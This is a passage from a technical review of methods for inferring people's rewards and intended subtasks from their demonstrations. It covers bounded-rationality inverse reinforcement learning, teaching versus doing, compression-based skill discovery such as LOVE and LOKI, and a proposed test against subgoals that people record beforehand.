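The last term is the person's general habit of pressing A, which the observer has to subtract before inferring anything about rewards. This person presses A on 89 percent of all trials. The table shows what three observers would infer if they all know that β is 2. The true value is −1.

| How the observer treats habit | Inferred value of A minus B for picture Y |
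| --- | --- |
| Ignores it (plain softmax) | 0.07 |
| Subtracts it, based on all trials | −1.00 |
| Subtracts it, based only on trials with picture Y | 0 |

The last row matters when an observer records only unusual situations. For example, an observer who films a driver only in emergencies doesn't see what the driver does the rest of the time, and so can't separate habit from preference.

The correction also has a limit. If β is low enough, the person always presses A, and the observer can't tell whether the person prefers A for picture Y, doesn't care, or prefers B too weakly to bother remembering it. An observer who looks for the shortest explanation will probably settle on "wants A", because that takes fewer bits than a different goal for each picture.

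Changing how often each situation occurs would help. If the two pictures appeared equally often, the same person's best policy would be to press B for picture Y 88 percent of the time, while someone who really preferred A for that picture would keep pressing A.

### Modeling people's limits

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, propose a general method for inferring limits of this kind. One such limit, decision complexity, measures how far a person's policy departs from a default set of action probabilities. It leads to nearly the same formula as policy compression, except that the default can come from outside the person, such as clinical guidelines.

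They illustrate the method with simulated doctors who can order another test or give a diagnosis. The payoff is −1 for a test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. One doctor overreacts to test results, and another reads them correctly but needs less evidence before deciding. Both tend to diagnose a disease after two positive tests, whereas an unbiased doctor would wait for a third.

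Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the doctors have no such biases, so it attributes the haste to their values. The true ratio of the value of a wrong diagnosis to that of a correct one is −3.6, but the method infers −2.7 for the first doctor and −2.6 for the second. This makes both appear to care less about errors than they do, and it barely distinguishes them. Jarrett and colleagues' method does distinguish them, but only because they supply the true rewards and infer the biases, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is to infer both at once. The simulations also used a default that made all actions equally likely, so they didn't test whether the method can correct for a habit.

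Chan and colleagues studied how much a person's biases interfere with inferring that person's rewards. They simulated people with about eight types of irrationality, such as shortsightedness and excessive optimism, in small random tasks and a driving task. When the observer wrongly assumed that people make only random errors, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior, much like those of the observer with the wrong code.

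When the observer had the correct model, however, some biased people were more informative than perfectly rational ones. In the driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in the same way under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, so their behavior revealed about one of the two bits needed to identify the reward function.

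People with limited policy complexity could be more informative for a similar reason. A person with no limit presses B for picture Y whether B is worth slightly more than A or far more. A person with a limit presses B more often as its value rises, so an observer can learn from their mistakes how much they care. But Chan and colleagues did not test this kind of limit, and they studied only simulated people. They found that an observer who knows the type of bias but not its strength often does much better than one who assumes random errors. This is encouraging, since nobody will know a real person's β exactly.

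Other work models limits on planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), the observer assumes that a person searches for a partial plan, carries it out and then plans again. This lets the observer infer a goal even when the person backtracks or makes a mistake they can't undo. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) extends the idea from goals to programs, which can include subgoals and conventions about the order of steps, and allows for imperfect planning of both the steps and the movements. This is closer to what an observer needs in order to identify subtasks.

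In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. They tested the method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched what the person did in situations held back from training.

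| Method | Crossing | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 55% | 63% |
| With foresight that varies by situation | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, with no inferred rewards | 69% | 79% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves the predictions. But direct imitation predicts people's actions best without inferring what they want, so accurate prediction is not good evidence that a method has found the right rewards. Nobody knows the true rewards of these 99 people, so the study can't check whether the new method came closer to them than the standard one. The two methods' inferred rewards correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving.

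### Demonstrators who know they are teaching

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, but people act differently when they want someone to learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a beginner, who might make a point of washing their hands after touching raw chicken.

In their model, a teacher thinks about what an observer would infer from each possible sequence of actions j. The teacher then chooses a sequence with probability

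P(j|R) ∝ P_observer(R|j)^α,

where α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most informative sequences. Someone teaching the idea of even numbers would pick 2, 18 and 202 over 2, 2 and 2 for the same reason.

Ho and colleagues tested the model with two experiments of about 60 people each. In the first, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the choice of route could make a difference, people showing a partner took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

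In the second experiment, some tile colors were safe and others lost the participant points. People who were teaching by demonstration took detours across the safe colors and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard method for inferring rewards learned more from these demonstrations than from efficient ones, even though it assumed that nobody was teaching.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that it is risky for an observer to assume that a person is teaching. Suppose an observer wants to know whether people may walk on the grass, considers both answers equally likely, and sees someone keep to the pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker is equally likely to choose either surface, but a teacher always chooses the grass. An observer who assumes the person is an ordinary walker therefore becomes 67 percent confident that the grass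 is off limits, while one who assumes the person is a teacher becomes certain. If the person was in fact an ordinary walker, there is still a one in three chance that walking on the grass is allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that an observer who wrongly assumes a person is teaching never learns more than one who wrongly assumes a person is just doing the task. When the person is just doing the task, the observer learns most by assuming so. If the person teaches instead, an observer who still makes that assumption learns at least as much as before, provided that the teaching helps such an observer.

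They also tested both assumptions on the human demonstrations from the tile experiment. Assuming that people were just doing the task worked slightly better even for those who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach. Estimating how much each person was teaching predicted their actions better but did not make the inferred rewards more accurate.

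Teaching could help an observer identify subtasks. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note that pauses, repetitions and exaggerated movements can take on special meaning in a demonstration. These cues can help the observer separate essential actions from incidental ones. For example, a cook who stops and points at the boiling water marks a subgoal more clearly than a repeated pattern would.

But teaching could also mislead an observer who relies on compression. A teacher who goes back and forth between two safe tiles produces a repeated sequence. The shortest description may include that sequence as a subroutine, which would lead the observer to mistake it for part of the task. Teachers may also divide the task differently for a beginner. An experienced cook might present filling the pot, lighting the burner and waiting for bubbles as three separate steps. An observer could recover all three and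 still not know that the cook thinks of them as a single step, boiling water, when cooking alone.

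## Tests of recovering subtasks from demonstrations

To test whether compression recovers a demonstrator's subtasks, researchers need a record of those subtasks that doesn't come from the behavior itself. It could come from the task's designer, from observers, or from the demonstrator. Only the demonstrator's account is direct evidence of what they intended, but it is the hardest to collect.

### A penalty on subroutine calls

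Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, trained neural networks to divide demonstrations into subroutines with a short description. Their method, LOVE, addressed a weakness of earlier methods, which looked for the subroutines that reproduced the demonstrations most accurately. Accuracy alone can't determine where the boundaries go, because a separate subroutine for every action reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, and so does a single subroutine for each whole demonstration.

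LOVE learns what each subroutine does in each state and when it stops. With that knowledge, a list of subroutine calls is enough to reconstruct a demonstration, so LOVE penalizes the length of the list:

L = n × H,

where n is the average number of calls per demonstration and H is the average number of bits needed to specify each call. The method minimizes L while keeping the reconstruction accurate.

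In the simplest test, the data were sequences of 18 colored frames, in six runs of three. Each run had a 40 percent chance of being yellow, 40 percent of being blue, and 20 percent of being green, so the entropy H of a run's color is 1.52 bits. Encoding a sequence run by run takes 6 × 1.52 = 9.1 bits, while encoding it frame by frame takes 27.4. LOVE averaged 9.1 bits. VTA, an older method that doesn't penalize code length, averaged 10.9 bits and found the boundaries less accurately, although it reconstructed the frames about as well. LOVE occasionally used fewer bits than the best exact code because it reconstructed the frames imperfectly.

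LOVE minimizes L(D|H), the length of the data given the subroutines, but omits the other half of the minimum description length rule, L(H), which is the length of the subroutines themselves. Suppose each demonstration collects three different objects out of ten. Naming the objects one at a time takes 3 × log₂ 10 = 9.97 bits. With a separate subroutine for each of the 720 possible ordered sets of three, naming the right subroutine takes only log₂ 720 = 9.49 bits. LOVE's formula therefore gives a slightly lower value for the 720 subroutines than for ten reusable ones, even though defining the 720 would take far more bits. Limiting the number of subroutines can prevent this, and Jiang and colleagues point out that neural networks already tend to learn simple solutions.

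### Boundaries drawn by the designer

The main test of LOVE's boundaries used a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent collected three objects in a set order. Jiang and colleagues counted a boundary as correct if it separated one trip to fetch an object from the next. In the table, precision is the share of inferred boundaries that were correct, and recall is the share of correct boundaries that the method found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

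| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO with a minimum subroutine length | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA with a minimum subroutine length | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

DDO is another older method without a length penalty. Both older methods put a boundary after nearly every action, so they found almost all the correct boundaries, but about four in five of the boundaries they placed were wrong. LOVE also required subroutines to last at least three steps during training. The same requirement barely helped the older methods, so the penalty on calls probably explains most of LOVE's advantage.

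In 2022 this was good evidence that compression could find structure that other methods missed. But the test was easy in one respect, because picking up an object was a separate action. A rule that put a boundary after every pick-up would have scored perfectly without compressing anything.

All 2,000 demonstrations also came from a breadth-first search program rather than from people, and Jiang and colleagues chose which boundaries counted as correct. LOVE recovered a structure that the designers had built into the task rather than what a demonstrator had in mind.

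Their other tests measured how quickly an agent could learn new tasks with the subroutines. DDO with a minimum length had an F1 of only 0.35, yet its subroutines helped about as much as LOVE's on new tasks with three objects. DDO's subroutines moved the agent toward objects but stopped at seemingly random places. With five objects and a reward only at the end, only LOVE's subroutines led to high rewards. The three-object result shows that a subroutine can help an agent learn even if it ends in the wrong place, so faster learning is weak evidence that a method has found the right subtasks.

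### Later methods and human demonstrations

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* that on harder tasks, LOVE's penalty can still leave a whole demonstration as one subroutine. In their method, a language model first divides each demonstration into pieces of up to five actions. The method then merges pieces into subroutines, partly by looking for a short description. In one example, putting a microwaved apple slice on a table takes 44 actions, which the language model divides into 13 pieces with labels such as "Navigate to kitchen step 1".

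The later stage can merge these pieces but not split them, so the language model proposed every final boundary. The model receives only the goal and a list of actions in words. It can draw on how people usually describe cooking, but it has no information about how this particular cook planned the meal.

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) infers subtasks from people's demonstrations on a real robot, such as gripping and locking a box. The method groups moments if the movement heads for the same place and sensor readings, such as the force of contact, are similar. It uses the Chinese restaurant process, the rule by which Tomov and colleagues assign states to regions, but it doesn't minimize description length.

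Willibald and Lee define the intention of each subtask as reaching its subgoal. This is a sensible way to program a robot, since the robot can move on once it reaches the subgoal. But the method therefore assigns a subgoal to every segment, even one where the person was only steadying the box.

In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test against labels. They used 71 demonstrations of three kitchen tasks from a standard robotics benchmark. Each task had four subtasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. Their method, LOKI, is given the task label for each demonstration, but not where the subtasks begin and end. It finds boundaries by separating the parts unique to one task from those that several tasks share, then detecting sudden jumps in a network's reconstruction error.

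In the published plots, LOKI's boundaries line up well with the benchmark's subtasks. The people who opened the microwave presumably meant to open it, so the subtask labels are probably closer to intentions than the boundaries in LOVE's test. The labels still don't show whether a person thought of opening the microwave as one step or as reaching, gripping and pulling. Zhu and colleagues say the subtasks match human intuition, but they rely on the plots, including one in which similar movements appear close together, and did not ask anyone to judge the segments.

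LOKI also forces all demonstrations of a task to have the same sequence of subtasks. This makes the robot more reliable, but it removes the differences between demonstrators that an observer would need in order to learn how a particular person divided the task.

A model with no subtasks predicted the demonstrations better than LOKI did, with an average error of 2.1 compared with 6.9 for LOKI's better version. As in the studies that infer rewards from people crossing roads and driving, accurate prediction does not reliably show whether a method has found what people had in mind.

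### What human onlookers use

People who watch everyday activity largely agree on where one action ends and the next begins, and they tend to put the boundaries where someone starts or completes a goal. Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017), in *A Goal Bias in Action*, likewise found that the boundaries adults perceive line up with points of intent in the actor's behavior. If the actor identified those points, such a result shows that onlookers can recover at least some intentions by watching, but if other onlookers identified them, it shows only that onlookers agree with one another.

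Statistical regularities are one cue that onlookers can use. Baldwin, Andersson and colleagues (2008), in *Segmenting dynamic human action via statistical structure*, found that statistical learning can help people segment action, much as it helps them segment language. For example, onlookers can learn which movements rarely follow one another and put a boundary between them.

Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, explain that movements that predict one another might reveal intentions because they are more likely to belong to the same intentional action. They found that people also use cause and effect, and combine it with this predictability to infer both where actions begin and end and what causes what. For example, if a machine starts only after someone presses a lid and then twists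 it, an onlooker has reason to treat the press and the twist as one action, even after seeing them only a few times.

Their model of onlookers and Correa and colleagues' model of people writing programs for the Lightbot robot both belong to a family of models in which a sequence becomes more probable the more often it has been used. This similarity is mildly encouraging, because an observer's conclusions are reliable only if the observer's code matches the demonstrator's. But two models in this family can still assign very different probabilities to the same plan.

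Agreement with human onlookers could also make a compression-based method look better than it is. *A computational model of event segmentation from perceptual prediction* suggests that people perceive events partly because the same patterns have recurred in different contexts. Compression also relies on recurring patterns, so it may make the same mistakes as onlookers. In a building with only one exit, both the method and the onlookers might mark "go to the door" as a unit, even if no one leaving thought of the door as a subgoal.

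### Identical actions from different programs

The Lightbot experiment provides records made by the demonstrators. Participants wrote their subroutines down, but someone who watched the robot would see only its actions. Correa and colleagues show two cases in which people wrote different programs that produce exactly the same actions. They did not calculate how often an observer would pick the right program, but the published counts are enough to do so for an observer who always chooses the shortest:

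| Actions by the robot | Length of each program | People who wrote each | How often the shortest is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 15, 15 and 18 | 50, 3 and 3 | 47%, choosing at random between the tied programs |
| 20 | 16 and 15 | 19 and 3 | 14% (3 of 22) |

In the 22-action case, the most popular program has 15 instructions and calls one subroutine three times, twice right after a left turn. The other 15-instruction program puts the turn and the call into an additional subroutine, which saves two instructions in the main program but takes two to define. Because the programs are the same length, an observer using MDL would have to guess between them, even though one is far more popular. In the 20-action case, MDL selects a single program, but only 3 of the 22 people wrote it.

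The observer would also be overconfident. In Correa and colleagues' fitted MDL model, removing one instruction makes a program about 2.7 times as probable. An observer who applied this model to the 20-action case and considered only these two programs would be 73 percent confident in a program that 14 percent of these people wrote. Watching the robot repeat the same actions would not correct this, because both programs produce exactly those actions.

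Correa and colleagues' grammar-induction model, which favors reuse, does much better. With the settings they use for illustration, it assigns the popular program about 14 times the probability of its equally short rival in the 22-action case, and 11 times that of its shorter rival in the 20-action case. An observer who chose the most probable program would be right for 50 of 56 people in the first case and 19 of 22 in the second.

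None of these percentages estimates how well either method works in general. Correa and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate where program length fails and their own model succeeds, and the counts cover only the programs they show. The counts also use the rewritten programs, which leave out subroutines called only once, so an observer trying to recover the originals would probably do worse. But the bonus for short programs should have made MDL more accurate.

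An observer can identify one subroutine more easily than the whole program. In the 22-action case, both 15-instruction programs contain the same basic subroutine, so an observer who picks the wrong program still correctly concludes that the person had that subroutine. This conclusion is right for 53 of the 56 people.

### How much a route reveals

In Correa and colleagues' navigation experiment, some participants made a trip during training and later named a subgoal for the same trip. The researchers looked at cases where the person had taken a shortest path and at least one other path was equally short. In 75.4 percent of these cases, the path agreed with the subgoal the person named on the explicit probe. If people had chosen at random among the shortest paths, 70.5 percent would have agreed. On the implicit probe, which asked for a location along the way, the figures were 70.6 and 65.2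 percent.

The differences are statistically reliable, but most of the agreement comes from the map. The named place is often on most of the shortest paths, so people pass through it whether or not they are aiming for it. If people otherwise chose their paths at random, they would have to go through their subgoal deliberately on only about one trip in six to raise the agreement from 70.5 to 75.4 percent.

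A single path therefore reveals very little. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain place was the person's subgoal. Taking 75.4 percent as the chance of passing through a subgoal and 70.5 percent as the chance of passing through the same place otherwise, Bayes' rule gives:

| What the observer sees | Probability that the place was a subgoal |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% |
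| The path goes through the place | 52% |
| The path avoids the place | 45% |

At this rate, an observer would typically need about 370 independent trips of this kind to become 90 percent confident of a correct answer. Using response times, which the calculation ignores, might reduce that number, because people slowed down at the places they later named.

The true link between subgoals and paths may be stronger than these figures show. People answered the questions about subgoals minutes after navigating, when they knew the map better but had to answer from memory. Someone could have used one subgoal early in training and preferred another by the end. Correa and colleagues separated the two measurements because asking about a subgoal first might have led people to go through the place they had just named.

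The order of the measurements could also have made the link look stronger than it was. A person might have named a place because they remembered passing through it on the same trip, even if they hadn't aimed for it at the time. Correa and colleagues say future research needs a way to measure subgoals during navigation without influencing how people plan.

### A test with subgoals recorded beforehand

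A better test would have demonstrators record their subgoals before they act. For example, each cook could plan a meal and privately list the main steps. The researchers would then film the cook at work and give a compression-based method only the actions from the film. They would finalize the method and its code before seeing any of the lists, so that they couldn't adjust either to match them.

Writing a list of steps before cooking could change how people cook. To check, the researchers could ask some cooks to list their steps only afterward and others not to list them at all. If all three groups cook in much the same way, the lists probably have little effect on behavior. If the groups differ, the results would apply only to people who have just stated their plans.

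The meals would have to include cases where the subtasks found by compression are likely to differ from those the cook intended. Some steps should recur only because of the kitchen's layout, such as walking around a table to reach the sink. Others should matter to the cook but happen only once, like the Lightbot subroutines that people wrote and called a single time. There should also be several equally good ways to make each meal, so that the cook's choice among them can provide evidence about the intended subtasks.

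A high score would mean little without comparisons. A simple rule, such as putting a boundary wherever the cook puts down a tool, might do as well as compression, just as a boundary after every pick-up would have scored perfectly in LOVE's test. People who watch the same films could mark boundaries too, which would show how much an onlooker can recover. The most important comparison would be with the lists of other cooks who made the same meal. If the inferred steps match another cook's list as well as the demonstrator's, the method has learned how people generally make the meal but not how this person planned it.

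The method should also output a confidence level for each step so that researchers can check its calibration. In the 20-action Lightbot case, an MDL observer would be poorly calibrated and would also choose the wrong program for most people.

People's lists are an imperfect record of their intentions. A cook may write down what a recipe would say, or leave out steps that have become automatic. Researchers could check some of the listed steps by interrupting the cook, for example by switching off the stove and bringing in water that is already boiling. A cook aiming for boiling water should move straight on to the pasta, while one following a fixed series of movements may still reach for the empty pot.

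Researchers could run a smaller version of the test with the public Lightbot data. They would give a method only the robot's actions for all 1,668 solutions, then compare the subtasks it finds with the subroutines people originally wrote, including those called only once. This would give a recovery rate for the whole experiment instead of results from two selected cases. However, a finished program may differ from the plan the person started with.
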